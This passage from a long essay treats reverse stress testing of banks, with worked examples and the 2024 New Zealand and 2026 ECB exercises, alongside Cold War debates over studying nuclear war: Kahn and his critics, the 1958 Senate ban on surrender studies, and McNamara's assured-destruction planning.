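An analyst who tested only house prices would conclude that the bank was almost indestructible, because prices would have to fall 60% to do the damage. An 18% fall is enough if unemployment rises with it. Breuer and colleagues proved that when the tester chooses only some of the shocks, the most plausible scenario sets every other variable to its expected value given those shocks, rather than leaving it where it was. The second row shows this rule.

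If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the bank has about a 0.15% chance of losing at least 3 points. That figure covers every combination of shocks that would cause such a loss, not just the scenario in the top row, which is the most plausible of them.

Earlier researchers had measured plausibility by the share of all possible outcomes that lie inside the search area, for example 95%. With this measure, the worst loss found can depend on how many variables are used to describe the portfolio. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who hold the same bonds, one using 150 variables to describe them and the other 310. Both search the central 95% of outcomes, but the second finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large, because the area has to extend further to hold 95% of the outcomes when there are more variables. Setting a limit on D avoids this.

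### A loan book with a hidden weakness

To see what a hand-picked scenario could miss, Breuer and colleagues modelled a bank that had lent 100 borrowers €10,000 each. The borrowers earned euros but owed Swiss francs. In an ordinary year, the bank could expect a profit of about €16,000.

An obvious stress scenario is a 3% fall in GDP, which was an extreme event in the researchers' model, 5.42 standard deviations from normal. It reduced the expected profit from the riskier group of borrowers by about €50, which makes the bank look extremely safe. But when the researchers searched for the worst scenario equally far from normal, they found one in which the bank lost €98,000. Compared with the expected profit, that is a fall of about 11% of the value of the loans, and regulators required capital of only 8%.

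The cause was the exchange rate. If the franc rose sharply, borrowers owed more in euros and many could not pay. The hand-picked scenario was severe enough, but it focused on a different risk.

For safer borrowers, the direction of the worst case depended on how far the researchers searched. Up to a distance of 4, the worst case was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's interest margin but still left it a profit of nearly €14,000. Up to a distance of 6, it was a stronger franc and a loss of €135,000. A moderately severe test would therefore have misled the bank, and a manager who acted on it might have bought protection against a weaker franc. This is a good reason to test beyond the point where results are comfortable, because the most dangerous shock may not be a larger version of the worst mild one.

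Summer and Breuer later described the key question of stress testing as which plausible scenarios cause losses big enough to substantially impair a bank's business (*Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, 2019). The FSA's question was very similar, although the FSA expected smaller firms to answer it mostly in words.

### When the distribution is wrong

All of this depends on S, which comes from past data, and on the bank's estimate of its own losses. The next table shows how the 0.15% in the two-variable example changes if one of the assumptions is wrong.

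| What is different | Probability of losing 3 points or more |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.15% |
| Unemployment and house prices are unrelated | 0.02% |
| They move together much more closely (correlation 0.9) | 0.4% |
| Extreme shocks are more common than in a normal distribution* | 0.7% |
| The bank loses twice as much from each shock as it thought | 7% |

\* Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations.

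The fourth row is the usual worry about financial data, that large shocks keep happening even though a normal distribution gives them tiny probabilities. The world recession in the example from Aikman's Systemic Risk Centre article was seven standard deviations from normal. Under a normal distribution, a shock that large should happen about once in 800 billion years, but it was roughly the size of the real collapse of 2020.

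The nearest scenario depends less on the assumed distribution than its probability does. The distribution in the fourth row has fatter tails but the same basic shape, so the nearest scenario is still a 4.2-point rise in unemployment and an 18.2% fall in house prices. Breuer and colleagues' method works for all distributions in this family, called elliptical, in which scenarios with the same D are equally plausible. It can fail outside that family. For example, two variables might be almost unrelated in normal years but fall together in a crisis, and then the scenario that looks nearest may not be the most plausible. If so, the bank would have ranked its routes to failure in the wrong order, which is worse than getting a probability wrong.

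The last row shows a bigger problem, at least for this bank. If its model understates its losses by half, a failure that looked almost three standard deviations away is only about one and a half away. Aikman argues that the models used in ordinary tests understate losses in this way when shocks are extreme. A reverse test run on the same model has the same fault. In an ordinary test, the bank reports an implausibly small loss from a terrible recession, while in a reverse test it reports that only an implausibly severe recession could hurt it. Working backwards helps when the choice of scenarios is too narrow, but it doesn't by itself fix a bad model.

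### New Zealand's test in 2024

In 2024, New Zealand's central bank asked 13 banks to find scenarios that would push their capital below the regulatory minimum. This is a tougher end point than a loss of a few percentage points for a bank that starts with plenty of capital, because the bank has to lose all of its spare capital to reach it. *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) describes how each bank chose a scenario suited to its own business, modelled the result, and adjusted the scenario's severity until its capital landed roughly on the target.

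Good Returns' *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers* (2024) reports that peak unemployment in the scenarios ranged from 8% to 18%, and the fall in GDP from 3% to 24%. New Zealand's unemployment rate reached 11.2% in 1991, so at least one bank thought it could breach its minimum in a recession with lower unemployment than the country had already been through. That might be an alarming discovery, or the bank might have added some other disaster that caused most of the losses. The central bank did not name the banks, so outsiders can't tell whether this one was among the four largest.

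Most banks included a geopolitical event. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Financial stability at a glance*, the deputy governor, Christian Hawkesby, said that six of the 13 had made it a key element. Others chose an earthquake, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, another pandemic, or a volcanic eruption around Auckland, which stands on 53 extinct volcanoes. Some of these would make little sense for German banks, but in New Zealand foot-and-mouth could close the export markets that dairy farmers depend on to repay their loans.

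Several banks thought that a combination of events was the most likely way to breach the minimum. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Geopolitical tensions highlighted as risk to financial stability* (2024), severe recessions often came with a second shock, such as a cyberattack or insurers withdrawing from parts of the market. A house that nobody will insure is poor security for a mortgage, so insurers can weaken a bank by withdrawing, even if no borrower misses a payment. Adams-Kane found that banks were paying more attention to this risk, although unemployment and property prices were still the most important causes of loan losses.

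Hawkesby said the results of the reverse test were shaping the design of future tests, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2025) then ran an ordinary test with two geopolitical scenarios. In one, trade restrictions spread around the world and New Zealand's economy shrinks by 6.5% over three years. This seems a sensible division of labour. The supervisor used the reverse test to collect ideas from people who knew the banks, then used the ordinary test to put the same question to all the large banks and compare their answers.

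The central bank has since used the method on insurers. *Reserve Bank’s Three-year Stress Test Plan 2026 to 2028* (Nicholls, Adams-Kane and Yankanna, 2026) describes a reverse test of the five largest life insurers and three health insurers, with results planned for late 2026.

### The ECB's test of 110 banks

The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise was much larger. The ECB set the loss at 300 basis points and told banks not to count on any government support beyond what governments had already approved, though central banks could still change interest rates in the scenarios. The ban on assuming further support matters because a bank that assumes a rescue can survive almost anything on paper, and governments did step in during the last two European banking crises. Each bank also had to describe the crisis as it would be before politicians decided how to respond.

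The banks' scenarios included military conflict, sanctions, energy shortages, political instability and cyberattacks. Some banks assumed an ordinary recession and others a recession with high inflation, and interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others. Losses came mostly from bad loans or lower interest income, depending on the scenario. When the ECB asked which operational disruptions might accompany the scenario, 86 of the 110 banks named cyberattacks, and 57 ranked them first.

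*Crisis?*, an article on the news site Risk.net, points out that the Strait of Hormuz closed in late February 2026, just under three months after the banks received their instructions, and that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. That focus may have been reasonable, because the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, and a bank that lends to exporters might have had good reason to worry about tariffs. Still, a bank that writes one scenario has examined only one route to failure, however carefully it worked backwards. The FSA had asked for a range of scenarios, and the ECB itself concluded that banks should consider several.

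The ECB was more critical of how some banks turned their scenarios into numbers. Some banks' losses had no clear connection with the loans that their own scenarios should have hit hardest. Some banks assumed that they would keep expanding their lending through the crisis, which would bring in income. But customers may not want to borrow in a war, and other lenders may not want to finance a bank that is losing capital. Several banks also showed hardly any strain on their cash, although depositors and lenders often start to withdraw money from banks that lose a lot of capital. The median bank began with liquid assets worth 186% of the cash it might have to pay out in a month of stress, and ended with 163%.

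The most useful findings were about how far the banks' rescue plans overlapped. About 59% would suspend or cut dividends, half would reduce or stop new business, 47% would tighten their lending standards, and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but if 40 banks try to sell loans in the same month, they will get poor prices, and their intended buyers may be other banks that are also trying to sell. When half the banks cut lending at once, businesses that depend on credit may fail, which makes the recession worse for every bank. Some banks also expected to raise new capital from investors during the crisis.

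The ECB could see the overlap only because it had asked all the banks about the same size of loss. Cutting costs and improving cyber recovery are less affected by the problem, since a bank can usually do them whatever the others do.

The results will not change the ECB's capital guidance, which is the extra capital it suggests each bank hold above its requirements. Serious faults in how a bank manages its risks could still raise its binding capital requirement. Like the FSA, the ECB was trying to get honest answers without making the exercise entirely optional in practice. An academic quoted by Risk.net in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* raises a different objection, that only a market could establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and no such market exists. A price would help a bank decide how much protection to buy, but the bank doesn't need one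 to see that its plan to sell loans won't work if everyone else is selling.

### How history came back in

A reverse test is supposed to free banks from a scenario writer's idea of what is plausible, but the ECB's target partly brought that idea back. Officials looked at the past 15 to 20 years, which included the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. In years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points. They set the target a little above that, in line with what an ordinary adverse scenario should be expected to show.

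So the banks could choose any scenario, but the loss it had to produce was based on past crises. Half of the cases are above the median, so some banking sectors have lost more than 250 basis points in a single year, and individual banks can do much worse than their national average. Governments and central banks also intervened on a huge scale in those crises, so the record probably understates what banks would lose without that help, which is the situation the ECB had asked them to imagine.

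The ECB's target was a minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose to go further. The others only had to explain a loss that most of them would survive. New Zealand's target does not have this limitation, because a regulatory minimum stays the same however mild the past has been. A bank with a capital ratio of 14% and a minimum of 7% would have to explain how it could lose 700 basis points, more than twice what the ECB asked for. It might search honestly and find no plausible way to lose that much. Its supervisor would then have to work out whether the bank was that safe or whether its staff and models had missed something.

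## Herman Kahn's case for studying nuclear war, and his opponents

Herman Kahn's critics accused him of something close to wanting a nuclear war, so he had to defend the idea that a decent person may study a disaster in detail. Bank supervisors take this for granted. They argue with banks about how severe a scenario should be, but nobody accuses them of wanting a recession.

Kahn was a physicist who joined the RAND Corporation in 1947, when it was a new research organisation, funded by the Air Force, that applied mathematics and economics to military problems. He first worked on the hydrogen bomb, then on nuclear strategy. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's book about him, describes his views as fairly ordinary at RAND but his manner as unusual. He gave three-day briefings and told jokes in them.

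Kahn and his colleagues opposed "massive retaliation", the Eisenhower administration's threat to answer serious Soviet aggression with an all-out nuclear strike. Kahn did not think anyone would believe a president would sacrifice American cities over an attack on Western Europe. He wanted planners to consider smaller wars as well, including how they might start and end. He set out his views in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), the book grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. A shorter book for general readers, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, followed in 1962. By then he had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a private research organisation.

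### Why Kahn thought it dangerous not to look

Kahn (1962) conceded in the opening part, *In Defense of Thinking*, that a nuclear war might be immoral, insane or highly unlikely. But it was "not impossible", and for him that was enough reason to study it. Bank regulators require their scenarios to be plausible as well as possible.

He also distrusted people's sense of what was likely. According to Wohlstetter's collection of extracts, Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 in December 1938 against a war in 1939. In August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters predicted no war, and war began within a month.

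Kahn's main argument was that refusing to look at a danger can bring it nearer. His example was the trade in girls for brothels in Victorian England, which he said lasted longer there than on the Continent because respectable people could not talk about it. The silence made it hard to organise action against the traders and left the girls, whose families had brought them up in ignorance, less able to protect themselves. He made the same point about diseases that people were too ashamed or frightened to mention to a doctor.

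*On Thermonuclear War* contains a better example, because it concerns nuclear weapons directly. Suppose American bombers stand unprotected on their airfields. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them by striking first. Its leaders would also know that the Americans, fearing this, might use the bombers before losing them. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. If the United States protects its bombers, it can wait, and the Soviet Union has less to fear from waiting too. An official who refuses to imagine the first hour of a nuclear war is unlikely to notice this danger and will probably leave the bombers unprotected.

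### Twenty million dead or forty million

Many of Kahn's opponents believed that any nuclear war would end in annihilation. If so, there would be little to study, because every scenario would have the same outcome. Kahn replied with a table in *On Thermonuclear War* titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". The United States had about 180 million people at the time.

| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
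| --- | --- |
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn wanted readers to see that the rows differ. If shelters turned a war that would have killed 40 million people into one that killed 20 million, they would save 20 million lives, although the war would still be by far the worst disaster in American history. Someone who describes both wars as "the end of everything" has no reason to build the shelters. Kahn's argument is that the distinction is useful for making decisions, and it holds even if the war is unlikely.

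The left-hand column is a scale of round numbers, and people can agree without any theory that 20 million deaths are better than 40 million. The right-hand column is a forecast that depends on how much industry would survive, whether people could grow food in contaminated soil, and whether there would still be a government to organise the recovery. Kahn relied on such forecasts when he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He answered that, with adequate preparations, most survivors and their descendants could still lead "normal and happy lives".

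Kahn defended his use of numbers by arguing that words such as "terrible" do not convey how terrible a nuclear war would be. He admitted that figures might give "an appearance of great certainty" and said he had scattered words like "might" and "about" through the book to prevent this.

### Three objections and his replies

Kahn sorted the objections to his work into three groups. Some people held that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail. Others held that only the military, or at least only the government, should do so, and in secret. The rest accepted that outsiders might do some of this work but did not want the public to see the results.

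People who opposed thinking about nuclear war at all usually argued that such study makes planners callous. Kahn granted that it looks hard-hearted. But the weapons existed, and most Americans wanted neither to give them up unilaterally nor to start a war to settle the matter, so somebody had to weigh the risks of keeping them, including accidents and unauthorised launches. Some people suspected that a man who studies war must like war, and Kahn replied that a surgeon may be a repressed sadist and still save the patient. Surgery textbooks also don't describe a tumour as "particularly deplorable", and he thought constant expressions of horror would similarly get in an analyst's way.

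Other opponents thought reason was useless in a field where irrational leaders make the decisions. Kahn said this was like claiming that nobody could design a safe insane asylum by rational methods because the inmates are irrational. The engineer allows for their irrationality. But the comparison overstates what strategists could know, because an engineer can learn from earlier asylums and from the people who escaped from them, and nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers.

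Kahn argued against leaving the subject to officials, because outsiders might have ideas that officials had missed. He had an interest in this argument, having just helped to found a private institute for such research. He also warned that if people called every attempt at detachment callous, specialists would discuss the subject only in private. The public would then know less, and would be even more outraged if it overheard one of these discussions.

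One opponent of public discussion asked Kahn to imagine a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The parent will decide on the spur of the moment, the opponent argued, so agonising beforehand does no good, and doing it in front of the children would be cruel. Kahn accepted that this might be true of the parent, but he said it was not true of a country, whose options in a crisis depend on what it has prepared. Even the parent might buy a ladder after thinking about fires in advance, and so save both children. Kahn also argued that laymen in a democracy have to settle the matter when experts disagree, and will do it better if they are informed. He was less sure of this reply than of the others, and wrote of the various objections to public discussion, "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

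### Where Kahn stopped

Kahn thought that people are often better off ignoring an evil that no amount of thought will reduce. Everyone is going to die, he wrote, and it is a good thing that few of us spend much time on the fact. By the same reasoning, a bank planning its capital can ignore a Yellowstone supereruption.

He also accepted that some technical details of weapons, including their weaknesses, had to stay secret. He acknowledged that this was a drawback, because citizens cannot judge whether nuclear tests are worth the harm unless they know what the military gains from them. But he thought that unclassified sources were often accurate enough, and that people could debate most of the big questions without secret information.

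His third limit was a warning against assuming that the worst is inevitable. People who are certain of annihilation see no point in preparing for anything else. Some will want to attack first while there is still time, and others will concede too much to avoid a fight. So exaggerating a danger can do harm in the same way as denying it, by persuading people that their choices make no difference.

None of these limits concerns how likely or credible a scenario is. In a 1963 paper, Kahn asked whether strategists might lose themselves in "a maze of bizarre improbabilities", and answered that too little imagination was a greater danger than too much. This relaxed view was reasonable as long as his scenarios were only aids to thought. Official force planners needed a firmer limit because their scenarios helped to decide how many missiles the country bought. But Kahn also used his scenarios to argue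 for a large civil defence programme. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), the political scientist Philip Green objected that this reasoning had no stopping point. Kahn gave no reason to think that his scenarios were likely, Green wrote, yet because anything could happen in war, he wanted the country to spend endlessly on being ready for everything.

### Does studying a war make it more likely?

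The most famous attack on Kahn came from James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*. In a 1961 review, Newman called *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed.

Other readers saw support for arms control in the book. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) notes with some amazement that the physicist Ralph Lapp classed Kahn among the disarmers, and a reviewer in The Harvard Crimson counted at least 15 concrete proposals for arms control. Newman was wrong if he meant that Kahn wanted a nuclear war, but there is a serious argument behind the abuse that does not depend on Kahn's motives. People who read a detailed account of how to fight and recover from a nuclear war may come to regard such a war as one of the things governments do.

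The critic Ronald Steel made that argument more carefully in The New York Review of Books in July 1965. For most people, he wrote, the unthinkability of nuclear war "is the only guarantee of its improbability". A strategist who makes such a war seem ordinary therefore weakens the main protection against it, whatever he intends. Kahn answered that governments would threaten one another and take risks anyway, so they had better understand what they were doing. Steel thought this answer "not such a bad one".

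This answer is a good one for officials, because they already had the weapons and the war plans, but it is weaker for the public, whose horror Steel saw as a restraint on those officials. Kahn himself relied on that horror. In *On Escalation* (1965) he argued that the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was uniquely clear and partly "ratified by emotion", and that two or three uses would weaken the belief that crossing it was exceptional or immoral. He opposed small battlefield weapons because they might blur the line, and he wanted the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

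So both sides believed that revulsion helps prevent nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether studying such a war weakens that revulsion. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite decades of open study. This is only weak evidence against Steel's view, because nobody knows how many crises would have gone better or worse if the strategists had kept quiet. The claim that writing about AI disasters may itself do harm is hard to test for the same reason.

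### What was wrong with the numbers

In 1962 Kahn complained that his opponents hardly ever attacked his methods, although the problems were so hard that there must be plenty to attack. Green attacked those methods at length two years later.

Green mainly criticised RAND's 1958 civil defence study, on which much of *On Thermonuclear War* rested. Nobody had observed civil defence in a nuclear war, so Kahn and his colleagues had to assume the size of the attack, the number of dead, the genetic damage and the effects on the economy. Green found few references to support these assumptions and no principle behind the choice of figures, so another researcher could not repeat the work. In different places, Kahn put the deaths from a "likely" attack anywhere between 2 million and 90 million, and Green wrote that "with this kind of 'data,' one can prove anything."

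An honest analyst might well arrive at a range this wide. Another group, the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University, estimated 15 to 90 million American deaths, depending on the attack and the defences. The mistake is to pick one point in the range and build on it. The New Left Review's *Thinking the Unthinkable* mocked this by agreeing that a nuclear war could have very few casualties, for instance if everyone had already moved to the moon. Kahn's own proposals included underground factories and caverns where New Yorkers could shelter during an attack, but an analyst who assumes that millions of people will reach the caverns in time has largely assumed a low death toll.

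Green's most damaging evidence was a passage from Kahn's own book. Kahn was fairly confident that a country like the United States could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties "if they occurred by themselves". But his team had not studied how these would interact, and he admitted to some doubts about what would happen if they all came together, as they would in a nuclear war. Doctors would be dead or ill when the number of patients was highest, and the survivors would need food from farms that had no fuel. Banks made the same mistake before 2007 by testing shocks one at a time.

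This criticism discredits the recovery times in the right-hand column of Kahn's table, but not the death tolls in the left-hand column. A war with 20 million dead would still be better than one with 40 million, even if nobody can say whether the economy would recover in ten years or ever. Kahn can therefore still defend his claim that precautions are worth comparing, but not his claim that most survivors would lead normal lives, because he had not studied the combination of effects that would determine whether they could.

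Such false precision could also make war look more manageable than it is. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) discussed genetic damage, medical problems and long-term recovery as risks that might affect a government's decision whether to go to war. A president who expects the country to recover in ten years may stand firm in a crisis when one who expects it to collapse would compromise. If the estimate is too optimistic, the study has made war more likely. Kahn's qualifiers, such as "might" and "about", are unlikely to help much, because advisers tend to remember the number rather than the qualifiers.

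Scholars disagree about how much credit Kahn deserves for his candour. Ghamari-Tabrizi judged it folly to play down the scientific uncertainty about survival. Her reviewer in the Washington Examiner called this unfair, because Kahn wrote openly of "chilling uncertainties" and held that no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on his speculations. Both have a point, because Kahn disclosed the gap in his analysis but went on recommending policies as if it were small.

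### How the premises chose the policy

Green also argued that the strategists' conclusions were built into their premises. He said they assumed that the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence, asked how to deter well, and presented their answers as scientific support for the policy. Green thought the danger Kahn described was so appalling that the obvious response was a desperate search for ways to disarm, but the RAND study had not examined disarmament.

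Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, made a similar complaint about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) he distinguished between trying to harm an opponent, to outwit him and to change his mind. Game theory deals with outwitting, so a strategist who begins with it has left out persuasion before doing any calculations, and will naturally end up recommending better threats. Green cited Rapoport on the defects of game theory as a guide to policy. Kahn used little formal game theory, so the criticism fits some of his colleagues better, but he did start from a contest between two armed opponents.

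Kahn's answer on disarmament was that hiding hundreds of bombs would be "child's play" for a great power, and that the cheat would have an enormous advantage if the agreement broke down. He also accepted that arms control was risky, but thought an uncontrolled arms race was probably riskier. So Green exaggerated when he wrote that Kahn had not really considered alternatives. But Kahn never compared a disarmed world with an armed one in the detail he gave to shelters, and that comparison would have tested his premise.

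Green saw a danger to democracy in this. Kahn had said that laymen must decide when experts disagree. If people count as experts only when they already support deterrence, laymen will hear very little disagreement. Any test could leave out disagreement in the same way if its designers all share the plan's assumptions.

Green called surrender "surely one simple way of surviving" and thought Kahn had also dismissed this option without analysis. By the time Green wrote, Congress had banned federal spending on studies of surrender.

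### The Senate bans studies of surrender

In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, reported in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that three research organisations working for the Defense Department were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and go on fighting. He wrote that one of them was studying when it would be better to surrender than to continue a war already lost.

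Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, put the article into the *Congressional Record*. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment*, he wanted to show that President Eisenhower had let the country's defences fall behind the Soviet Union's, and had little interest in surrender itself. When three Republican senators asked Eisenhower about the report, he was furious, and the Defense Department sent an official to assure senators that the work was only theoretical.

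That did not satisfy Richard Russell, a Democratic senator from Georgia. He said he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan for surrender. His proposed amendment to a spending bill would bar the government from paying anyone to study or plan "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender, and would stop the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such a study.

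Most senators had in mind *Strategic Surrender* by Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at RAND. The book was mainly a history of how modern wars had ended. Kecskemeti had begun it under President Truman and worked on it part-time until 1958. In a closing chapter, he suggested that the threat of a nuclear attack alone might sometimes make a country give in, and he asked Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise. The Defense Department said it was mainly interested in what might make America's enemies surrender. The Republican leader, William Knowland, told the Senate that nobody had studied American surrender.

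This was probably not quite true. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, published that November, Phillips explained that he had meant a different study from Kecskemeti's, by another organisation. He did not name the organisation because he had learned of the work while interviewing its staff about something else. The editors of the magazine that printed his letter retracted their earlier denial that any such report existed. The Defense Department's account also supports him, since its official had described a wider study of all-out war that covered the conditions under which either country might have to surrender, though studying those conditions is far from planning to surrender.

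Some senators tried to slow the debate over what Time called "the year's silliest issue". John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky said the amendment showed a lack of faith in the government. Richard Neuberger of Oregon asked whether the Senate would also forbid the president to paint the White House green if a newspaper reported that he planned to. Homer Capehart of Indiana objected that the debate helped Communist propaganda and asked for a secret session.

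The amendment passed by 88 votes to 2, the House accepted it, and it became part of the United States Code. The size of the majority is misleading. Two senators pointed out that a vote against the amendment would look like a willingness to surrender, and a vote for it would imply that someone had been planning to surrender. Frank Lausche of Ohio wished Russell had never offered it, but thought withdrawing it would now do more harm than good. Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania supported it because he thought voting against it would do more harm.

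A respectable argument for Russell's position is that an enemy who learned how much damage would make the United States surrender would know how much to threaten. But that is a reason to keep such a study secret, and the amendment banned secret studies too. The debate also drew far more attention to American surrender than a historical monograph would have.

Hardly anyone argued that defeat was impossible. Symington's complaint was that the Soviet Union was gaining a decisive lead in missiles. The lead did not exist, but many senators believed in it at the time, and they voted to forbid research into what might follow from it. Russell did not mind if the government studied surrenders from Attila's time, but he objected to any study of an American surrender, even as a theoretical exercise, because of what it would imply about the country. Bank boards before the financial crisis, by contrast,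 had to call a scenario implausible before they rejected it.

A surrender study could also have been useful. An Air Force general told Phillips that if a surprise attack destroyed three-quarters of America's bombers, the United States would lose ten cities for every Soviet city it destroyed. But as long as it had some means to resist, he said, it would have "something to bargain with". A president would need to know how long that bargaining power would last, and Phillips thought no serious study of such an attack could avoid the question. Such a study would have been close to a reverse stress test, treating surrender as the failure and examining the days before it.

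The law seems to have had little practical effect. In 1962 Kahn was openly asking how to "terminate a war" and how many lives a president would risk by fighting on in the hope of avoiding surrender.

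## How far beyond the expected threat nuclear planners went

Unlike Kahn, Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had to decide which scenarios the country would pay to prepare for. In 1965 the armed services wanted $50.5 billion over five years for strategic nuclear weapons and defences. McNamara recommended $27.3 billion and explained why in a draft memorandum to President Johnson dated 1 November, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965).

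McNamara's main requirement was assured destruction. After absorbing a Soviet first strike, the United States needed enough working weapons left to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union, so that Soviet leaders would never think an attack worthwhile. He wanted this "regardless of the costs". Protecting Americans if deterrence failed, which he called damage limitation, came second. In a bank regulator's terms, the first strike was the shock, the surviving weapons were the capital, and the damage they could do had to meet a hurdle rate.

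### How much destruction was enough

Nobody knew how much damage the United States had to threaten to deter a Soviet attack, since that depended on what Soviet leaders were unwilling to lose. Some strategists in the 1950s thought the prospect of ten million dead would be enough. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, two RAND researchers, disagreed in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959). They pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and recovered. And if Soviet leaders feared in a crisis that the Americans were about to strike first and kill 150 million, they might prefer to attack and risk losing ten million in retaliation. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted to threaten many times ten million deaths, but they accepted that "no exact line can be drawn".

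Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), reports that McNamara first wanted to be able to kill 25–30% of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered this to 20–25% of the population, or at least 50 million people, and half of industry. Two of his former analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gave the lower figures in a 1971 book, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. They called the standard a judgment by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

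There was better evidence for where to stop. Enthoven's office estimated what American retaliation would do:

| Warheads delivered (one megaton each, or the equivalent) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads add much less damage than the first, presumably because the first hundred have already hit the largest cities. Two hundred are enough to meet the standard, and beyond that the added damage falls quickly relative to the cost. McNamara still allowed a wide margin, since his 1965 cost estimates assumed that 400 would get through.

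Politics affected the size of the force too. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, who wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles (the main land-based type) because Congress would find that number acceptably large. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. A standard based on damage let McNamara argue against those requests by asking what the additional missiles would destroy.

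### Testing against the forecast

McNamara began with the threat American intelligence expected. The forecast for mid-1970 was 500 to 800 Soviet long-range missiles, against 1,054 American ones on land and 656 on submarines. He assumed the Soviet Union would attack by surprise and aim every available missile at American strategic forces. In that case, more than half of those forces would survive, and the surviving missiles alone could inflict the required damage.

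He then considered what to do if American missiles worked less well than expected. The country could insure itself with extra missiles or with bombers, but bombers were cheaper only if missile effectiveness fell below about half the expected level, or about 30% if Soviet air defences improved. This calculation was useful even though nobody could quantify the risk, because anyone who wanted bombers as insurance now had to argue that the missiles might really be that bad.

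### The higher-than-expected threat

The severe case was based on technology the United States was developing itself. American engineers were well advanced in developing MIRVs, warheads that travel on one missile but can each hit a different target. They had begun work on an interceptor that could destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere. McNamara asked what would happen if the Soviet Union deployed accurate MIRVs and a large missile defence system at the same time.

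He had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing MIRVs, or that it had even done much work on decoys, a simpler technology. He considered the combination unlikely. But the Soviet Union was technically capable of it over the next ten years, and he thought the consequences were serious enough to prepare for.

McNamara built up to this threat in stages. He first supposed that the Soviet Union reached the top of the forecast, with 800 missiles by 1972. Even then, it could not prevent retaliation. He then supposed that it stopped at 650 missiles and put MIRVs on its largest type, the SS-9. If the MIRVs were accurate enough, they could destroy the American missiles on land, but the submarines could still retaliate. Finally, he added the interceptors.

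| Soviet forces in the most severe case | July 1969 | July 1970 | July 1971 | July 1972 | July 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles | 650 | 650 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| SS-9s with MIRVs (included above) | 25 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Reliable interceptors | 800 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

The United States could cope with either half of this threat alone. It could counter the interceptors by adding decoys and other "penetration aids" to its missiles, for less than a tenth of what the interceptors would cost the Soviet Union. But if MIRVs had already destroyed most of its land-based missiles, the interceptors might stop enough of its submarine-launched missiles to prevent unacceptable damage. Kahn's team had failed to study this kind of interaction in its work on civil defence.

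The assumptions were deliberately harsh. With up to 15 warheads on each SS-9, 200 missiles could carry 3,000 warheads, or three for every Minuteman. McNamara assumed that half of these warheads would land within 1,200 feet of their targets, although his estimate for an ordinary SS-9 in 1970 was about 3,000 feet. He also assumed that the Soviet Union would have MIRVs on the same date as the United States. He believed it could build such forces at some point in the 1970s, but not on this timetable. Censors removed the results for the surviving American forces before releasing the document, so outsiders cannot check how close the United States came to failing the test.

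The analysis also exposed two weaknesses that more missiles would not fix. In 1968, an attack on the underground centres that controlled the Minuteman force could disable more than 500 missiles, unless the Air Force could launch them from an aircraft instead. McNamara had already approved the money for that. The second weakness was harder to fix. The best answer to the severe threat was to rely more on submarines, but the Navy's main way of reaching those in the Atlantic depended on two very vulnerable transmitters, so the submarines might survive but never receive the order to fire. Wohlstetter and Rowen had warned in 1959 that the Air Force should pay more attention to communications and less to weapons. Six years later, McNamara thought it was too early to choose a new system, though he gave the studies a very high priority.

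### Options before deployments

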